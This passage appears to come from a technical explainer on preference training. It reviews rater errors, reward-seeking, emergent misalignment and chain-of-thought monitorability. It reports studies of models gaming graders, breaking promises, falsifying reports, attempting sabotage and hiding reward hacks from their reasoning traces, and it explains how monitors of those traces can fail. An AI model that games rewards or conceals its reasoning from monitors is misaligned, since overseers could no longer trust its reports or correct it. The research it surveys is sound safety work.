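People couldn't tell the better chatbot from the worse one until they saw the outcome. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests where higher scores are better, the hindsight version averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings.

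A language model supplied all the training feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people gave the ratings. The human participants chose from a few fixed questions and read replies written in advance. Those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A television's resolution is easy to simulate, but the effects of a medical treatment or a career change can take years and depend on many other events. A simulation that got those effects wrong would reward bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need more than a simple simulation.

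### Raters who miss a swapped choice

Wu also tested whether raters notice when their choices are switched. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained their decisions. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One person had chosen a response that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, in which Lucifer was itself a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

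This suggests that many mistaken clicks would go unnoticed even if raters were asked to explain their choices, and that raters may invent some of their explanations afterwards. Developers who train judges on people's written reasons should therefore be cautious about them. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen. The experiment does give some evidence about the choices themselves, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

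To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu swapped different shares of the preference labels before training. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at 16% wrong labels for a small reward model and at 33% for a larger one. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were wrong.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 1 point means people prefer A to B 73% of the time. If 20% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 64% of the time, and the gap falls to 0.57. A still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. The smaller gap may do little harm under GRPO, which ignores the scale of the scores. The greater danger is that wrong labels reverse the order of close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal nearly disappeared,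 but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

Replacing people with model judges brings other problems. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when Wu stated the models' choices correctly and then pressed them to switch, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

### When raters disagree

Raters can also disagree because they hold different beliefs or values. Suppose that a patient has a sore throat and raters compare three recommendations: a full dose of an antibiotic, half a dose, or none. Half the raters believe that the infection is bacterial and want a full dose. The other half believe that it is viral and want none. Both groups rate half a dose as a tolerable second choice:

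| Recommendation | Score from group 1 | Score from group 2 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Half dose | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| No antibiotic | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Group 1 prefers the half dose to the full dose in 27% of comparisons and group 2 in 95%, so the half dose wins 61% overall. By symmetry, it also beats no antibiotic 61% of the time. A single reward model that fits these percentages ranks the half dose first, although neither group would choose it and it is bad advice whichever group is right. If the reference model makes each recommendation a third of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ recommends the half dose 98% of the time.

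One remedy is to give more weight to some raters and comparisons than others. Standard DPO treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability and the most likely true preference together, repeatedly using each estimate to improve the other. They then weight each comparison by

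$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(s/\lambda)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if all the raters who picked a side agree and 0 if they are evenly split, after adjusting for reliability, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises. For equally reliable raters and $\lambda = 0.5$, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.53. Huang and colleagues report better alignment than with standard methods. Their formula never reduces a weight below 0.5, however, so even an evenly divided comparison counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

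The method assumes that each comparison has a true preference, which is reasonable when some raters are careless or lack expertise. But it can mistake a consistent minority view for unreliability and give that group's votes less influence. In the antibiotic example, a throat swab could settle which group is right, whereas weighting the votes wouldn't.

Developers can also correct the data after a bad answer appears. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, search for the training comparisons that best explain the answer's high reward. They make the reward model unlearn those comparisons, then retrain the policy on the prompts that produced bad answers while keeping its behavior on other prompts close to what it was. Someone still has to recognize the bad answer, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators often failed to do.

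Despite these problems, Liu, Shi and Sun's case for comparisons still holds for requests with no single correct response. No objective test can show which of two condolence letters is kinder, but a reader can compare them in a minute, and the reader's reaction is much of the letter's purpose.

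## Do models learn the intended goal or learn to please the grader?

Raters and reward models score only what a model does, so policies with different goals can earn the same reward. Suppose a company trains an agent to check invoices, and a grader examines every report. One policy aims to find the errors, and another aims to get a high score. If the grader catches every mistake in the reports, both policies do careful work and earn the same reward. If the company then uses the agent on invoices that nobody will review, and the agent can tell, the policy that aims to find errors still does careful work, but the one that aims for a high score no longer has a reason to.

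Training can't separate the two policies because it only maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x d(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where $d(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in training. If unreviewed invoices never occur there, $d(x)$ is zero for them, and a policy can do anything with them without changing its reward.

A well-known example is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run right, which no longer works if the coin is moved. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features drive how the agents' goals generalize. In coding tasks, the tests that determine the reward are often very salient, so a model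 could plausibly learn to pass the tests instead of learning to write working software.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward hacking is about what a model does, while reward-seeking is about how it chooses what to do. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of all four combinations:

| | Behaves as intended | Exploits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reason about the reward | Solves a coding task without thinking about the score | A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points |
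| Reasons about the reward | Could fake a test result, but expects a grader to notice and refrains | Expects the fake result to score higher and submits it |

The boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent had no concept of a grader, so it can't have been trying to please one.

Sycophancy can also arise in either way. A model might agree with users out of habit, because agreement scored well in training, or it might work out what raters like to hear and say it. The two models could give identical answers, but if both learned that raters now prefer blunt criticism, only the second would immediately change its answers.

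### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, built a test on this idea. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

Describing the grader in a prompt can reveal whether a model tries to please it. Researchers asked a model from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and included stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But other models recognize such prompts as tests. When GPT-5.5 was given a prompt in which a grader and users had different preferences about code, it treated the contrast as a test and followed the users' preferences.

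The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. A language model wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and the team fine-tuned the tested model on them. The documents described what the grader and some other authority preferred, but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the tested model had no examples to imitate.

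Most of the preferences concerned coding style, where neither option is better. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. The team trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another on documents that say the opposite. It then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The grader gap is

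$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a model's code has feature $f$ (here, comprehensions), $G$ is what the grader prefers and $D$ is what the other authority prefers. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the users has a gap of −100. A model that writes comprehensions 70% of the time whatever the documents say has a gap of zero.

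The documents must also describe an authority whose preferences oppose the grader's. In early experiments, the documents described only one authority's preferences, and models assumed that others shared them. After reading that European law required comprehensions, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must want them too. If the documents described only the grader's preferences, a model might likewise write comprehensions because it inferred that users wanted them.

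### What happened during o3's training?

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from one reinforcement learning run for o3. They combined three style choices with every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each combination had two versions of its document set, so they fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

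The average gap in favor of the grader across 14 coding evaluations grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the documents set against it. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on short Python problems, but on two of the four main evaluations it was smaller and, for some pairings, uncertain.

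The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, they swapped positions. The test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

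| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. The team used log-odds for the coding-style results because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, which can make a strong effect look small.

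The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the same rate before it had read any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make it much more dishonest. By default, it behaved as if finishing was what counted. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in another test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

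These results don't show that preference rewards cause reward-seeking. The o3 run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause. A preference reward could have a similar effect, since it also comes from a grader whose preferences a model can learn, but it could also weaken the effect by rewarding honesty. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different rewards and measuring the gap as training proceeds.

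### Does the test measure what it should?

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team thinks its training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

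A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained with verifiable rewards until they learned to cheat on coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster, which is consistent with this difference.

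Documents about coding style have nothing to do with how Redwood's models cheated, so models that had learned only a few specific tricks would be unlikely to start responding to a grader's style preferences. But these models learned to cheat under verifiable rewards, so the results can't show what happens when a model learns to exploit a preference reward.

### Could it be habit, or a guess about what users want?

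Much of what looks like reward-seeking could have a more ordinary explanation. A model may have learned that programming tasks come with automatic checks and that good code passes them. It may also infer that a user who set up a check wants the code to pass it.

The grader gap rules out the simplest versions of both explanations. A fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the documents do, and the documents state that users prefer the opposite style. But they describe the preferences of programmers around the world, so a model could still reason that the particular person it's working for wants the code to pass. This reasoning is less plausible in the honesty test, because the documents state that the company's leadership demands honesty, and breaking a promise to a supervisor is hard to mistake for what the supervisor wanted.

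The trend may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) failed to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too light or too different from o3's to produce the effect. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the test became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the setup didn't suit it. Each study covers only one training run, so together they can't settle how common the trend is.

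Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, goes much further than its evidence and writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Training surely hadn't rewarded that act, so he argues that the models must have derived it from a broader pursuit of high scores. The incident is good evidence against a narrow habit, but weaker evidence against a broad habit of finishing tasks by any available means, which could lead to the same break-in without any reasoning about a grader.

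Researchers could distinguish these by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the model believes that anyone will score it. A habit of finishing at all costs should survive when the grader disappears, while reward-seeking should weaken or change direction. They can also intervene inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. A habit that didn't depend on the grader shouldn't have responded. (Reading the model's reasoning traces is another option, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.)

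### Why would training favor one motive over another?

If two motives always earned the same reward, training would have no reason to prefer either. A simple model shows what changes when they don't. Suppose that a model reasons about its grader in a share $p$ of its attempts, and that those attempts earn an average reward of $r_s$, while the others earn $r_o$. If training adjusts the log-odds of $p$ to raise the average reward, the push towards reward-seeking is

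$$p(1-p)(r_s - r_o).$$

When the two kinds of attempt earn the same average reward, the push is zero. If reasoning about the grader raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.7, the push is 0.001 when $p$ is 1% and 0.025 when $p$ is 50%. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, then faster as it becomes more common. Geodesic, a research group, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a toy model of how a language model's traits before reinforcement learning affect what it learns.

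Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, develops a general mathematical framework for such questions called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several models and training pipelines.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. If that is right, the variety of the training could matter as well as the amount. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates in one coding environment. A trick that works only there can be reinforced by all 1,000. If the developer instead spreads the updates evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one is reinforced by just 10, while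 a strategy that carries over perfectly can still be reinforced by all 1,000. Finding out what the grader checks could be such a strategy, because nearly every environment has a grader.

Trying to find out what the user wants could also help a model in many environments, as careful reading and arithmetic do, so variety doesn't favor reward-seeking over every alternative. Which motive training strengthens more depends on how often the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. When the reward model gives a higher score to a confident wrong answer than to a correct one, aiming at the score earns more reward than aiming at the truth. Adding tasks with the same flaw would give reward-seeking more chances to spread, while adding tasks whose graders catch the error would not.

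The starting model matters as well. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) predict motivations from how well a pattern of thinking leads to behavior that training reinforces and how likely the pattern was to begin with. Their example is a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and for its score from a reward model. Desires to write good software, to pass the tests or to score well with the reward model could all lead to high reward. If they do so equally well, the one the model started with has an advantage.

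A model that appears to seek reward may have a different goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other motives plausible. For instance, a model might aim to keep its current behavior from being trained away. It would act much like a reward-seeker during training but might respond differently to information about its grader, so a test that changes only beliefs about rewards could fail to detect this motive.

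### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to exploit its grader can also become misaligned on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments where cheating could earn a reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned in situations where nobody had trained it to misbehave, such as attempting sabotage while working as a coding agent.

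After standard RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks. A developer who tested only the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the problem. In the training objective, $d(x)$ was high for conversations and close to zero for agent tasks, so the reward could correct the model's behavior in conversations while doing little to change it elsewhere.

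Safety training on a wider range of situations was more effective, and so was preventing the cheating. In a stranger remedy called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it treats cheating as something its instructions allow, so it has less reason to learn to defy its developers.

The evidence on inoculation is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the same question at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A reader points out that a prompt asking the model to cheat led to the most misalignment on average, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the misalignment rates were low on all tests except one, and the error bars were fairly wide, so the ranking of the prompts may be due to chance.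 Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which common remedies could hide misalignment until a particular context triggered it.

Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests why inoculation might fail. The method is meant to connect cheating with following instructions instead of with a desire for reward, but it might instead strengthen that desire and tie it to the environments where the developer used the prompt. The model's behavior during training would look the same in either case.

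Another proposal is to remove information about graders from the training data, so that models know less about the graders they might try to please. Puria supports removing details of specific tests but is wary of removing general knowledge about graders. Models currently seem to meet automated graders' criteria literally but try harder to understand what people mean. If a model could no longer tell an automated grader from a person, it might start taking people's requests literally too. Puria presents this as one possible scenario, not the most likely one, and reports no experiment to test it.

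### Training on better behavior

If misconduct can spread from one kind of task to another, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait training produced such improvements, but OpenAI didn't release the data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with open models and data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved on trait tests in new subjects and on other alignment tests, and it became harder to push into a harmful persona. The effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

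A reward-seeker could also improve on such tests without changing its motives, by learning from the training that graders now reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint did something similar when it read that its grader valued honesty. Preliminary evidence suggests that this limits how far safety training carries over. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, deliberative alignment training meant to reduce scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

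In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment that severe. The company couldn't find a single root cause, but it believes that changes to its training environments have since reduced the biased reasoning it found. It has also added new tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. A model can pass only by giving up or admitting that it's stuck, and a grader that rewards finished tasks would have trained it not to do either.

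## Does the written reasoning stay an honest account of the decision?

Reading an agent's reasoning trace may be the simplest way to find out whether it is trying to please its grader. Traces can also expose more ordinary faults. Suppose a bank uses a reasoning model to assess loan applications. The model rejects one and cites the applicant's low income, but its trace shows that it also counted the applicant's ZIP code against them, which the bank forbids. A reviewer who reads the trace can reverse the decision and look for others like it. If the model had used the ZIP code without mentioning it, the reviewer would have read the trace and wrongly believed that the decision followed the bank's rules.

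Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the output. A trace that leaves things out can still be useful, so they also ask whether it is monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect a particular problem, such as a plan to cheat.

### What traces leave out

Researchers can't directly observe everything that drove a decision, so they plant something that should influence it and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this by adding misleading hints to questions. According to Young's summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them, with some disclosure rates as low as 25%.

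Young extended this method to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each of 498 multiple-choice questions came with one of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, an earlier answer or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint:

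| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two-thirds of these cases. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases. When they used leaked or otherwise improper information, they mentioned it only in the trace in 62.7% of cases. Models also varied widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a related word, although 93% of its traces did.

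Young hypothesizes that training causes this gap, because a model rewarded only for correct answers may learn to leave out hints where mentioning them would look suspicious. But a program that checks the chosen letter gives the same reward whether or not the answer mentions a hint. A preference reward is a more plausible cause, since a reward model may well prefer an answer that explains the science to one that credits a leaked answer key. The comparison between models doesn't settle which reward is responsible. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward scored only R1's final summary, yet R1 was among the most open models, with hints appearing only in the trace in 23.7% of cases.

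The figures are also less exact than they look. Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including mistakes the model might have made without it. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace could easily contain for other reasons. When models followed the professor, more than 97% of traces contained a search term, but a judge model that read the full reasoning for a companion study rated only 53.9% of such cases as faithful. Young found elsewhere that the choice of classifier alone can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

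Reasoning traces can also be misleading when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which a model took a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. To test whether the models had failed to notice, the researchers had each one check its own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a bad step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed one, but also in 40 of the other 56. If it had flagged solutions at that rate regardless of quality, it would have caught all 13 only about 1% of the time, so it had some ability to recognize these errors. That doesn't prove it recognized them while writing the solutions. Weaker models did worse, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model caught three of ten.

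### Should the grader read the trace?

Developers can score the final answer alone, as DeepSeek did for R1's helpfulness, or the trace as well, as it did for R1's safety.

One argument for scoring the trace is that a good answer can hide bad reasoning. In the loan example, a grader that sees only the answer has no reason to object to a rejection based on low income. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that supervising the reasoning could also make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

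The model may learn to write traces that the grader rewards, even if they are inaccurate. If the grader penalizes any mention of ZIP codes, the model can avoid the penalty by ignoring ZIP codes, as the bank wants, or by using them without saying so. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that penalizing bad thoughts in a model's reasoning can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave.

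When the reward doesn't score the reasoning trace, training puts less pressure on the trace to look good. Korbak and colleagues compare such a trace to the model's internal activations, which training shapes only insofar as they help produce a highly rewarded answer. The trace may therefore contain things that training teaches the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

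Google has published some results from scoring the trace. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the traces, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

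If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, there were 126 at the end. Hacks that went unmentioned in the traces would have risen from 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often the traces mentioned hacking would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

In a comparable run where the traces were hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the traces is therefore the likely cause, although both runs were small and Google used neither to make a production model.

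Even companies that try not to score traces have done so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has also graded some traces unintentionally. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

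Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably make an exception and score a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behavior and made its traces only slightly less informative. The developer would need a way to measure how much less informative the traces became, and counting admissions of bad behavior isn't enough.

### How a reward on the answer reaches the trace

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't isolate it from training. The policy writes a trace $z$ and then an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. In its simplest form, a reinforcement learning update changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

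$$A(x, y)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\Big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage, which depends only on the answer's score. Each $\nabla_\theta$ term is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the text it refers to.

The first term makes the trace more likely whenever the answer scores above average, which is how Bhaskar and colleagues' models learned to plan better without a direct reward for their plans. The same process can also make decisions less reliable, even if the traces remain faithful. If a reward model scores confident answers higher, and the policy writes them more often after traces that skip the counterarguments, the policy may learn to consider less evidence.

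The second term concerns the answer, but the same parameters produce the trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that training answers to look good to a preference model can therefore put some pressure on the traces too. If the bank's model learns never to write "ZIP code" in an answer, it may become less likely to write it in a trace, much as mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

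People can also create pressure on the trace. If raters see the trace when they compare answers, it can influence their choices, and a reward model trained on those choices may pass on that influence even if its input never includes a trace. Developers also read traces to find tasks that a model can cheat on, then fix those tasks before the next training run. Cheating that appears in the traces is more likely to be fixed, so the remaining cheating may increasingly be the kind that doesn't appear there.

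It's unclear how strong these indirect effects are. In Google's comparison run, mentions of hacking hardly changed when the traces were hidden, which suggests the effects can be weak. But a preference reward can respond to any wording in the answer, so it might affect traces more than a check on correct answers does.

Preference training may also help keep traces readable. Korbak and colleagues note that before reasoning models, training was shaped almost entirely by text that people had written or evaluated. Training that rewards only outcomes lacks this influence, and models can drift away from readable English, as R1-Zero did. A preference reward could therefore make a trace easier to read but a less honest account of the decision.

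### Are traces becoming less informative?

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace may reveal what a model is doing. Some tasks require more consecutive reasoning steps than the model can carry out internally, so it has to use the trace as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to write out its reasoning, even though it doesn't need to. This tendency is a weaker safeguard because training can change it, and many consequential decisions don't require long reasoning. A model could reject a loan because of a ZIP code without writing anything down.

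Better models need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a written trace and how well they control what a trace contains. Models reasoned better without a trace when their perplexity after pretraining was lower. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so a perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also helped models reason without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over the trace.

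OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. The link to perplexity means part of the problem starts in pretraining, before any preference reward. Not scoring traces would avoid one source of pressure, but it wouldn't stop a better-pretrained model from doing more of its reasoning internally. The finding about control concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show how much preference rewards contribute.

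draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence for the link and asks all frontier labs to publish it for their own models. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that reuses the same layers several times and so allows more reasoning before each token. OpenAI's standard tests found that Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

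The evidence on whether models can control their reasoning traces is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often kept failing after noting in the trace that they were failing. Larger models did somewhat better, but when a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained with reinforcement learning on math, its compliance rate fell more than tenfold.

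That result and OpenAI's November finding can both be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Math training does little to reward a model for following instructions about how it writes its trace. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned open models to follow such instructions (METR, 2026). The models' average score on OpenAI's test rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, even though the training instructions came from a different test. Preference training often rewards following instructions in answers, and it would be useful to know whether this skill carries over to traces.

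Models are poor at controlling their reasoning traces, which suggests they are less likely to deliberately disguise their reasoning when they know someone is reading. Training can still change what a model writes, as it did in Google's small run. OpenAI acknowledges that direct training pressure on traces could make them harder to monitor even if models remain poor at controlling them.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

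### Rewarding informative traces

Training might also make traces more useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the average of

$$\log \frac{P(o \mid x, z)}{P(o \mid x)}$$

over the traces $z$ and outputs $o$ that the model produces for a prompt $x$. Suppose the bank's model rejects a certain application half the time overall, but 95% of the time after writing a particular trace. When it writes that trace and rejects the application, the logarithm is $\log(0.95/0.5) \approx 0.64$. If the trace had left the probability at 50%, the logarithm would be zero.

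This reward requires no labels and no monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade a particular monitor. The team tested it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. One had learned to compress its traces, another had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on artificial documents. In models without degraded traces, the training made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and made the traces more relevant to the final answer.

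But a trace can predict a decision without giving the real reason for it. If the bank's model always writes that the applicant's income is too low before it rejects someone, the trace predicts the rejection perfectly, even if the ZIP code caused it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write traces that look monitorable while it conceals some of its reasoning. The bank can test a suspicion this specific without relying on the trace, by submitting the same application many times with different ZIP codes and seeing whether the rejection rate changes.
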